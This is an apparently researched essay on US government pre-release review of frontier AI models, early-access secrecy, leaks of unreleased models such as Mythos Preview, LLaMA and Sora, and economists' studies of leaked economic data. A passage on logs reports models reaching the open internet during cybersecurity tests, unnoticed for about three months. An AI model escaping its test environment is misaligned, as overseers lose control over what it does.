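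The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, left on 19 November. Otto (2026), in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*, reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, would fill the post temporarily. Cairncross's office had received the customer lists, so the change could affect who gets the next model, but there is no public sign yet of a new policy. In early December, neither the framework nor the partner list was public.

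### Twenty, one hundred or two hundred organisations

Published counts of organisations with early access range from about 20 to more than 200, mostly because they cover different models. The GPT-5.6 preview has about 20 partners, while Axios counted more than 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June. Anthropic had been choosing those partners since April, before the executive order existed, so the larger count does not show how many organisations the government cleared.

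It is less clear which model the count of roughly 100 refers to. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy gave that figure on 5 August for organisations that had access at the time, but she did not name a model (De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). She can't have meant the GPT-5.6 preview, because that model had been public for almost four weeks. She most likely meant Mythos 5, which only vetted users could get.

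### Is it licensing in practice?

Some critics think that the government now licenses frontier models, despite the order's disclaimer. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the fullest version of this argument. In it, Adam Conner argues that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Conner returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), for the legal site Lawfare, so the two articles represent one critic's view.

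But Conner is not alone. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of politics, called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began.

The argument depends on the order of two events in June. OpenAI's main competitor lost its best models, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to the government's request. No official needed to threaten OpenAI, because it could see what might happen. Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future model, and a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

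The comparison with licensing is convincing for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI went through much the same steps as a company applying for a licence. It had a finished model and a planned launch, officials asked it to wait, and it opened the model to everyone only after they agreed.

No developer is known to have declined to take part and suffered for it, so Conner goes further than the evidence when he writes that the administration is punishing companies that don't comply. The Commerce Department acted over a suspected flaw in models that were already public, and Anthropic could not have refused to join a framework that didn't exist. Nobody outside the process can say whether a developer that declined would face an export order, lose government contracts or hear nothing more about it.

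Defenders of the programme can point out that the order's text makes participation voluntary. De Mooy, who is critical of the secrecy, agrees that an executive order can't create a licensing regime unless Congress has passed a law granting that power. This is a good answer to the claim that developers have a legal duty to wait for clearance, but it doesn't help a developer who expects trouble for ignoring a request. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rule-making, and such discretion can influence developers without any formal licence.

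The security case is stronger, because it makes sense for the government to look at models with Mythos Preview's hacking ability before criminals can. IAPP reports that White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos, and De Mooy calls pre-release review reasonable in principle. They mostly disagree with the White House about rules and accountability.

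There is also a case for secrecy. If developers knew exactly how the benchmark worked, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. The partner list contains commercial information, and thieves who wanted a powerful hacking tool could use it to choose which companies to break into. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosing its national security records could cause "grave damage".

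These reasons apply much better to the benchmark and the list than to the framework. A critic quoted by the Daily Signal accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw none for hiding "how the program works". Publishing a time limit or an appeals procedure would not help an attacker. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials clear the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but while the list is secret, the excluded committee might never find out.

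### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy proposes a test of whether the process has real rules or runs on officials' discretion. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about it. As of December 2026, none of the five questions has a complete answer.

De Mooy asks what makes a model "covered". The reported definition (closed, state of the art, a risk to national security) is too general for a developer to predict whether its next model will qualify. She wants a public threshold alongside the secret tests, and points out that export rules have worked this way for decades. Those rules openly state the encryption key length and chip speed at which controls apply, while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

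The obvious public measure for AI is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier US threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer knows how much computation a model will use before training starts, but De Mooy thinks this is a poor measure of danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same computation and further training can add dangerous skills with little extra computation. She would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

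The order allows a review to last up to 30 days, but it doesn't specify when that period starts, whether officials can extend it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy suggests that when the 30 days end, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This would probably do more than any of her other proposals to make the programme voluntary in practice, because a developer could wait 30 days and then release the model without defying anyone.

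De Mooy asked who decides on access and by what criteria. The withheld records indicate that officials approve names from developers' customer lists, but their criteria are still secret. She also warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. That worry is more serious now than when she wrote, because a university lab that buys little from OpenAI may never appear on a customer list.

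A developer that disagrees with a decision has no known way to appeal it. De Mooy asks for written reasons and a review by a different authority, which companies in aviation and pharmaceuticals already get. The order provides for neither. Anthropic got its models back after nineteen days, but that did not establish a procedure for other companies to follow.

De Mooy's last question is what the public will learn, which so far is very little. The government has not committed to regular reports on the models it reviews, and the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy calls for yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes. A figure such as "six models, with a median review of 20 days" seems unlikely to help an attacker.

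### Proposed changes, and the UK and EU

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests keeping the benchmark secret but bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as separate assessors. The NSA director currently helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

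That would help with technical errors but do less about political pressure. The Defense Department would designate the assessors and already pays them, and it has been in court with Anthropic, so the assessors would not be ideal judges of Anthropic's models.

Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A water company or a maker of hospital software could then check whether it qualified. This seems the easier of the two proposals, because the criteria need not reveal anything about the benchmark or who is already on the list. It would also complete the answer to De Mooy's question about access.

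The EU regulates developers more openly but has less say over who goes first. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. These duties are compulsory, unlike anything in Section 3, but developers don't have to clear early customers with officials.

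The UK relies on agreements with developers to get models for UK AISI to test, and the institute examined GPT-5.6 Sol this way. It is unclear whether foreign governments can count as trusted partners under the newer US framework. When Axios asked in August, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply.

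## How is secrecy enforced, and what has leaked anyway?

Developers protect an unreleased model with contracts, checks on the people who get access, and technical limits on what those people can do. But two of the best-known leaks of 2026 happened in a blog-publishing tool and an outside contractor's systems, which these protections barely covered.

### NDAs, embargoes and vetting

An NDA gives the developer grounds to sue a recipient who talks, so it works best on firms and professionals with money and a reputation to lose. In 2023, OpenAI warned applicants to its Red Teaming Network that projects often came with an NDA or stayed confidential indefinitely. But a developer can't sue until it finds out who talked, which is hard when staff at twenty companies know the same thing. An NDA also doesn't bind a journalist who never signed it.

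An embargo is easier to keep because it ends at launch, when reviewers who respected it can publish at the same time as everyone else. The developer's main threat is to deny early access next time to a reviewer who breaks it. That won't deter a reviewer who values one big story more than future access.

Developers rarely publish either kind of agreement, though OpenAI released its GPT-2 sharing contract in 2019. The published rules of the newer security programmes give much more detail on who can join and how participants must protect their accounts than on what participants may say about a model.

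By vetting applicants, a developer can catch an impostor or a company with no record of security work, but it can't predict what an honest applicant will do a year later or whom they will let see their screen. If the developer vets only the organisation, it also relies on that organisation to choose its employees and contractors carefully.

### Accounts, servers and logs

If every login belongs to one named person, the developer can trace a leak and cut off that person's access without affecting other users. Short-lived digital keys, which Anthropic requires of its verified users, limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. Neither control prevents a legitimate user from entering questions for a friend.

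Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers is probably the most effective control, because the developer can still cut recipients off. But recipients can save the model's answers. They can also write a program that passes strangers' requests to the model, as a group of artists did with OpenAI's video model Sora in 2024.

This arrangement relies on the developer's own security. In October 2026 outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and Slack messages. Anthropic said they did not reach the weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It makes sense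 to guard the weights most closely, but an intruder would expect to find launch dates and early test results in meeting notes and staff messages.

Logs record who used a model, when and for what. A developer can use them to spot misuse or work out afterwards what happened, but only if someone checks them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). It had begun its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, the earliest incident was in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Nobody leaked anything in these cases, but the models' misbehavior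 shows how long a problem can go unnoticed in the logs.

Detailed logs are also unpopular with customers who don't want a developer to store their confidential code. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. If the monitor misses something, investigators will presumably have far fewer records to search.

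### Secure rooms, code names and sanctions

A developer or government can also make people use a model in a secure room or on an isolated network. Statistical agencies do something similar when they put journalists in a lock-up, and the US framework reportedly requires a high-security environment for the government's 30-day review. A secure room stops people from copying outputs or lending out a login, though they can still remember a striking test result and tell others about it.

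Secure rooms work much better for officials checking one model than for companies that want to use it. A bank that wants to scan its own code would have to bring the code into the room, and an evaluator may need weeks of work with its own software. Isolated networks can also fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of the summer's incidents to a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm and admits "a failure of operational security". Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for those tests, so the firm's error mattered more than it would have with an ordinary public model.

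Code names let staff and suppliers discuss a model without revealing what it is, but they offer little protection once somebody explains them. By 10 April 2026, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI was preparing a model known internally as "Spud" that might match Mythos in cybersecurity.

In the same month, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, briefly showed some paying users a menu of unreleased models. The menu included GPT-5.5, "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha" (Miller, 2026, *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*). Users could guess roughly what GPT-5.5 was from its name, but they could learn very little from "arcanine". A code name doesn't stop anyone from trying a model, however, and some developers tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI closed the menu.

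Developers usually punish rule-breaking by withdrawing access. This is a serious threat to an evaluator or security firm that needs the next model to do its job, but outsiders who would never have been invited have no access to lose. Developers rarely disclose whom they have cut off or why, so it is hard to tell how often they do this.

### Anthropic's unpublished files

On 26 March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Roy Paz, of the security company LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had separately found and reviewed the material.

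The software Anthropic used to manage its blog made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and it typically gave each one a web address, so nobody had to break in to get the files. Anthropic blamed "human error". After Fortune told Anthropic about the files, the company stopped the public from searching the file store or retrieving documents from it.

Most of the files were probably of no interest. Many were old images, banners and logos, and Higgins, of IT Brew, was mistaken to describe all the nearly 3,000 documents as being about the model. A few were more sensitive. One file's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and another file described a private retreat for European chief executives at an English manor house, where the guests would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

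The draft post revealed most of the details about Mythos, but the model itself did not leak. The post placed Mythos in a new tier, called Capybara, above Anthropic's Opus models and described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also set out the plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. The official announcement came twelve days later.

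Controls on recipients could not have prevented this leak. Fortune would have had the story even if every early customer had signed an NDA and kept to it. A publishing tool that kept files private by default would have prevented the leak at almost no cost.

### The fall in security companies' shares

The leak appears to have pushed down cybersecurity stocks the next day. Nolan wrote in April that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable fell by between 5% and 11% after Fortune's report. Investors worried that customers would need fewer traditional security products if AI models could do the work. Partway through trading on 27 March, ShareCompare (2026) recorded CrowdStrike down 5.4% and Tenable down 8.3%.

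The leak was probably not the only cause. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that tracks the sector, lost 4.5% that day, according to VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* (2026), but geopolitical tension and weak consumer sentiment were also pushing down the wider US market. Bloomberg's *Hackers Using AI Give Cybersecurity Stocks a Shot at Momentum* (2026) notes that security shares had been dropping all year along with other software shares. No published estimate separates the effect of the leak from these other pressures.

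Some analysts thought investors had misread the news. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026) cites two of them. One argued that a more dangerous model would increase the need for cybersecurity experts. The bank Berenberg pointed out that Claude could already find and fix flaws in code, so the reported abilities were not new in principle.

The sector fell again on 9 April, two days after Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview. Zscaler lost 11.4%, CrowdStrike 7.5% and Palo Alto Networks 3.9%, even though the last two were launch partners, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. If investors had learned everything that mattered from the March draft, the announcement should have had less effect. Perhaps they hadn't fully believed the draft, or the shares were falling mainly for other reasons.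 By 21 May the sector had had its best rally on record, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026), so people who sold in March because of the leak may have regretted it.

### Mythos Preview on Discord

Outsiders gained access to the model itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a channel on the chat platform Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

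One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was located, helped by information from an earlier data breach at another company. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) adds that the group had tried several other methods first.

The group used the model for at least two weeks, but the full duration is unknown. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access. Later that month, the trade site VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had shut the group out.

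The group apparently used Mythos for quite dull tasks. Tech Brew relays Bloomberg's description of members "building simple websites", and one member said they wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group avoided hacking tasks for a less innocent reason, to keep Anthropic from noticing. If so, monitoring had some deterrent effect even though it failed to expose the group.

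Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic's statement mentioned only Mythos Preview.

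Several controls failed together. The contractor's employee had presumably passed some vetting and signed a confidentiality agreement. Miller, writing on a site for investors, reports that the group used shared accounts and keys belonging to authorised contractors. If so, Anthropic would have had trouble telling an outsider from a legitimate tester, and limiting each account to one person might have exposed the group within days. The model's location also offered less protection than Anthropic may have expected, because people who knew the company's naming conventions could guess it.

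Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". He has a point here, since Anthropic's rules for Glasswing partners were strict on paper. But technical controls also depend on someone applying them everywhere, including at a contractor little known outside the company.

### Llama and Sora

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

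Meta had vetted the applicants and made them accept a licence, but it had no technical control over the weights after they were downloaded, so a single dishonest or careless recipient was enough to leak them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this had little effect on the number in circulation. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, so the secrecy would not have lasted long anyway.

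In November 2024 a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video model, leaked access to it in protest. They put up a public web page where anyone could use it to make videos. In an open letter they complained that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that they couldn't share any video without its approval. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback.

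The page worked for about three hours before OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists, including those who had no part in the protest. The weights had never left OpenAI's servers, so nobody could keep generating videos. Sora went on general release about two weeks later.

The threat of losing access didn't deter these artists, because they objected to the terms of that access. Their leak was brief because they wanted everyone to see it, but the Discord group kept quiet and had access to Mythos Preview for more than a hundred times as long.

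### Four kinds of leak

Leaks can involve the model's weights, use of the model, facts about it or its release date. They differ in how much the developer can undo.

| What leaks | Example | Can the developer reverse it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | LLaMA, 2023 | No | Every copy, with no monitoring |
| Use of the model | Sora, 2024; Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, for future use | Anything people made or found with it |
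| Facts about the model | The Mythos draft, 2026 | No | The information, until the developer publishes it |
| Release date | The GPT-5.6 memo, 2026 | Only by changing the date | Nothing of value after launch |

A developer can only partly undo unauthorized use of its model. It can close the account, but it can't take back a working attack that someone wrote with the model, or make them forget a flaw the model found in a bank's software. If the Discord group told the truth, it got only some websites from the model.

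Most leaked facts stop mattering once the developer publishes them, but information about how a company works is an exception. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code, more than 500,000 lines, for about three hours, according to Miller. The files belonged to Claude Code, the program that many developers use to work with Claude. Nobody could run Claude from these files alone, but three hours was long enough to copy them, and competitors could study the design long afterwards.

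Some people bet on the release date. It is the only one of these secrets that a developer can change after it leaks, but launching earlier or later would disrupt the plans of every partner preparing for the original day.

One kind of leak can lead to another. The Discord group found Mythos Preview partly because an earlier breach had revealed how Anthropic did things. A developer that ranks its secrets by how much harm each could do if it leaked alone may therefore protect dull technical details too little.

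### Was a leak inevitable?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said the leak of Mythos to outsiders "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 or so companies in the programme probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

The general argument is sound because the risk adds up over thousands of people, even if each one is very unlikely to leak. A later section works through the calculation. Publicity increases the risk by attracting people who enjoy a challenge. Tim Mackey, of the software security firm Black Duck, compared Anthropic's marketing of Mythos to a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers compete to break into a system.

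But this leak is weak evidence for Lindner's claim. The known route was through a contractor that evaluated models, and no public report blames any of the thousands of employees he had in mind. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before 7 April without a known leak of access. If Anthropic had invited only ten companies, it might still have needed the contractor, and the group could have got in the same way. The number of organisations with weak security may matter more than the number of people with access.

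Whether the claim holds also depends on what leaks. With thousands of people involved, some fact about the model or its launch will almost certainly get out, because it takes only one person telling a friend. Unauthorised use is less certain, since someone has to share a login or run a service for outsiders. Glasswing partners never had the model's weights, so doubling their number would do little to increase the chance of a leak like LLaMA's. Theft of the weights depends mostly on the developer's own staff, its computer suppliers and the skill of intruders.

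Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have breached the model, since a random Discord forum had managed it. This is possible, but he offered no evidence, and the forum had the advantage of a member who worked for the right contractor. But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. The public learned about the Discord group because someone familiar with it talked to Bloomberg and demonstrated the model, and an intelligence service with the same access would have kept it secret.

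### Would open release have been worse?

A defender of restricted access could reply that even a leaky restriction does less harm than giving the model to everyone. When outsiders briefly get to use a model, as happened with Sora, the leak reaches few people, leaves a record and ends when the developer closes the account.

Mythos Preview fits it less well. The Discord group had access to the model for at least 16 of the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement and the public release of Fable 5, about a quarter of the time Anthropic was holding back models of this class. Anthropic or its contractor presumably had some record of the group's activity, but Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it learned of the problem from Bloomberg rather than from those records.

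Open release on 7 April would still have been much riskier than a handful of hobbyists having Mythos Preview, because criminal groups could have paid to use it. The delay also gave defenders time to fix flaws. On 21 April, the day Bloomberg published its story, Mozilla announced that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. If the model had been openly released, attackers could have used it to look for those flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

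The size of this benefit depends on how much Mythos added to what attackers already had. Fortune reported that most analysts agreed public models could already carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes in minutes. This makes the leak look less serious, but it also weakens the case for restricting the model.

Open release is also a weak standard to judge the leak against. Anthropic could have kept the same partners but required personal accounts and closer monitoring from its contractors, which would have preserved the benefits for defenders at a lower risk. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) similarly argues that the breach weakened the rationale for restricted release without entirely defeating it, and that the group's good intentions were no safeguard.

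Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) argues that either Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed and the leak was a colossal failure, or the leak was no big deal and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the model could have been dangerous and Anthropic lucky, since a tool that can break into banks does no damage while the people who have it are making websites. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's description of the model, but not of its security, because Anthropic had no say in who got access through the leak.

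## What do early releases of economic data show about leaks?

Governments publish inflation, employment and similar figures at a fixed minute because traders act on them immediately. Some people always see them sooner. In official statistics, pre-release access means showing finished figures to named people before publication. A lock-up is a secured room where journalists read the figures but cannot communicate until the release time. People who leak figures rarely confess, but trading on a leak helps move the price, so economists can look for leaks in market data.

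### How to find a leak in prices

A trader can profit from seeing a figure early only if it differs from what the market expects. Economists therefore start with the standardised surprise:

surprise = (actual figure − forecast) ÷ standard deviation

The forecast is usually the median of the predictions that professional forecasters submit to Bloomberg. The standard deviation measures how much the gap between the figure and the forecast varies from one release to the next. Dividing by it puts surprises about jobs, prices and house sales on the same scale. If forecasters expect prices to rise by 0.2% in a month, prices actually rise by 0.4%, and the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, the surprise is +2.

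The next step is to check how the price moved before the release. Ordinary trading should push it up about as often before good surprises as before bad ones, so the effect averages out to roughly zero over dozens of releases. If the price tends to move early in the direction that the news later justifies, some traders probably knew something about the news in advance. Economists call this early movement pre-announcement drift.

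Price drift before a data release can't show who traded or how they knew. Using drift to detect leaks also requires a scheduled release time and a published forecast. AI launches usually have neither, so a similar leak would be much harder to detect.

### Britain before and after July 2017

Until 2017, British ministers, advisers and officials could see many official figures 24 hours before everyone else. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended this on 1 July 2017, and the Bank of England followed on 24 July. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) used the change to test whether the figures had been leaking.

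They compared ten monthly announcements, from 2012 to 2019, with the price of pound-dollar futures, which are contracts to exchange the two currencies at a later date. They chose this market partly because it is unregulated and therefore attractive to someone trading on a leak. Six of the announcements came from the ONS or the Bank. Private organisations published the other four, two house price indices and two surveys of purchasing managers, and did not show them to officials in advance. (Until April 2014, some traders did get the purchasing managers' surveys two minutes early, and the economists adjusted their timing to allow for it.)

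Only six of the ten announcements moved the pound. Four were official series that people in government had seen early: retail sales, consumer prices, industrial production and GDP. The pound drifted significantly before the release of all of these except GDP. This drift became clear about 30 minutes before the release and made up about 42% of the total price move on average. The other two were purchasing managers' surveys, which moved the pound only after their release.

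Suppose that strong retail sales raise the pound by a total of 0.20%. At the average rate, about 0.08% would come before publication and 0.12% afterwards. A trader who bought $10 million worth of pounds before the drift began would have gained about $8,000 by the time the public saw the figure, and another $12,000 by holding through the release.

After July 2017 the drift fell by about 94%, which would reduce the 8 hundredths of a percent in this example to about half of one hundredth. The price reaction at the moment of release grew by about 32%, as expected if news that used to reach the market gradually now arrived all at once.

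This is unusually good evidence of leaks because it compares the same figures before and after a single rule change. Skilled forecasters and traders who buy satellite images of economic activity can also cause drift, but neither group had a reason to stop in July 2017, when the rules changed. The economists also checked whether the Brexit referendum of June 2016 could explain the result and found that it could not. But they had only about 30 releases of each series after the change, and only two private announcements that moved the market enough for comparison. They treat the result as suggesting leaks and do not identify anyone who traded on one.

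Kurov and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why traders who could have had a figure for a day would wait until the last half hour before its release to trade. The value of trading *t* minutes before the release is μ − ½ρσ²*t*, where μ is the expected profit, ρ is the trader's dislike of risk and σ is how much the price normally moves. A trader who buys early risks losing money because of unrelated news, so a smaller *t* is better. But waiting until the last few seconds means buying everything at once, which pushes up the price the trader pays. Trading also gets busier shortly before 9:30, when the ONS used to publish, so a large order is easier to hide.

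The economists used a freedom of information request to learn how many people had seen GDP figures early. The list had 10 or 11 names from 2006 to 2009, 20 in 2010, 39 in 2011 and around 50 from 2015 to 2017. Despite this growth, GDP was the only market-moving official series without significant drift. The economists couldn't get complete lists for the other series, so they can't tell from their data how much each extra recipient adds to the risk.

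### The ministers' case for early access

The British government defended the practice in 2010, in the Cabinet Office's *Review of pre-release access to official statistics*. It argued mainly that ministers who see a figure in advance can respond as soon as it comes out, which lets the public hold the government to account. The rules had also become stricter. Since December 2008, most recipients had received figures no more than 24 hours early, down from as much as five days. Recipients could not reveal a figure or hint at its direction, and anyone who received market-sensitive data had to sign a declaration. The review found that the average list of recipients had shrunk by 22% and that there was no evidence of abuse.

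That last finding is weak, because the reviewers counted recipients and asked people inside government for their views but did not study trading. An official who had tipped off a trader was unlikely to tell them. The review's own evidence also weakens its case for early access. Ministers had lost up to four of their five days of early access, yet none had made an inaccurate statement as a result, and nothing suggested that the media had stopped covering the government's response.

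By 2017 more than 100 people in government were getting unemployment figures early, according to *Office for National Statistics ends controversial 24 hour 'pre-release' of data* (Chu, 2017). John Pullinger, the National Statistician, ended this early access after deciding that tighter controls introduced that March were not working. According to the ONS, attempts to get ministers to considerably shorten the lists of people with access had failed. Pullinger cited public trust as his reason and did not claim to have proved a leak. The ONS had investigated one suspected leak in 2011, after rumours that traders had learned early of an unexpected fall in inflation, but it never disclosed what it found.

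Early access can be unfair even if nothing leaks. In a letter to The Times, 114 academics and other experts complained that ministers could go into parliamentary and election debates with figures their opponents had not seen.

The ONS still makes exceptions for people who need a figure to make a decision in the public interest. The Bank of England, for example, can get inflation and employment data early if they are due out shortly before it sets interest rates. This is a much better reason than a minister's wish to comment, because the minister can speak an hour later with little harm, while the Bank would have to set rates without the latest figures. The ONS publishes details of each exception on its website. It lists eight entries for 2025, three of them for the Bank and the rest on subjects such as crime, migration and population. The White House has published nothing comparable about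 the companies it clears for early access to AI models.

### American lock-ups and the Federal Reserve

US agencies used lock-ups to give reporters time to understand the figures. For the monthly jobs report, reporters entered a room at the Labor Department 30 minutes before publication, read the data, asked questions and prepared their stories. They had to leave their phones in a container.

The rules were hard to enforce. One person used a phone during a lock-up, and a wire service once transmitted data early by accident. News organisations installed their own computer equipment, and the department's staff couldn't verify what it did. The department also banned one outlet, Need to Know News, after discovering that its business was sending data to financial firms over fast connections.

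In *Can information be locked up?*, Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) looked for suspicious trading during lock-ups from September 1997 to June 2013, mainly in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They mainly used the order imbalance (purchases minus sales, divided by purchases plus sales) rather than prices. With 54 purchases and 46 sales, the imbalance is 8%. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so they counted a trade as a purchase if it raised the price and as a sale if it lowered it.

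They found unusual trading before surprise interest rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 25 of 126 announcements, the new rate differed from market expectations by at least an eighth of a percentage point. In the half hour before those surprises, the imbalance between buying and selling was 8 to 9 percentage points higher in the profitable direction than before other announcements. The imbalance in this market is normally below 1%. Trading was not unusual in the preceding half hour, when journalists presumably did not yet have the news.

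Bernile and colleagues estimated that informed traders made between $4.5 million and $210.5 million in total from the 25 surprises. The range is wide because nobody knows which trades were informed. For the low figure, about $180,000 per surprise, they counted only the difference between purchases and sales. For the high figure, they assumed that an informed trader was behind every transaction, which is barely believable in such a busy market.

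The result is less solid than the British one. It comes from the 19 occasions when rates were lower than expected, and the six when rates were higher showed no effect. Under another standard definition of a surprise, only four announcements qualified and the pattern was no longer statistically significant. The economists also found no official document stating how long the Federal Reserve's lock-ups lasted, so they assumed 30 minutes.

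They found no abnormal trading before the jobs, consumer price or GDP reports, even though the Labor Department's lock-ups had caused most of the public concern. Those reports could still have leaked. They come out at 8:30 in the morning, an hour before the US stock market opens, when a large futures order would stand out, so someone with a leaked figure might have traded currencies instead.

### Drift before nine American announcements

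*Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2017) seems at first to contradict this. It found drift before nine of 20 market-moving US announcements between January 2008 and March 2014. The drift began about 30 minutes before the release and made up around 40% of the total price move, much as in Britain.

But the two American studies largely agree where they overlap. Neither found anything before the jobs or consumer price reports. Kurov and colleagues found drift before the first two estimates of GDP, but only in the price of Treasury futures (contracts on US government bonds). Bernile and colleagues looked for trading before GDP only in stock-index futures, and they did not study the other seven announcements, which included home sales, retail sales and consumer confidence.

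| Study | Announcements | What the economists measured | Where they found early trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurov and colleagues, Britain, 2012–2019 | Ten, six of which moved the market | Pound-dollar futures prices | Three of four official series, until July 2017 |
| Bernile and colleagues, US, 1997–2013 | Interest rates, jobs, consumer prices and GDP | Mainly purchases and sales of S&P 500 futures | Surprise interest rate decisions |
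| Kurov and colleagues, US, 2008–2014 | Thirty, 20 of which moved the market | Prices of S&P 500 and Treasury futures | Nine of the 20, but not jobs or consumer prices |

### Leaks, private data or better forecasts?

There is some evidence that leaks caused the American drift, because it was more common where security was weaker. Of the 20 market-moving series, 13 came out under strict federal procedures, and four of those drifted. Five of the seven from organisations outside the federal rules drifted. Three series went to journalists electronically, with no secure room, and two of them drifted.

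However, two of the nine drifting series were surveys that the Institute for Supply Management did not show to journalists in advance. For one of them, 62% of the stock market's move came before the release, so leaks through early press access can't be the whole explanation. Somebody inside the organisation may have leaked the results, or traders may have worked them out themselves.

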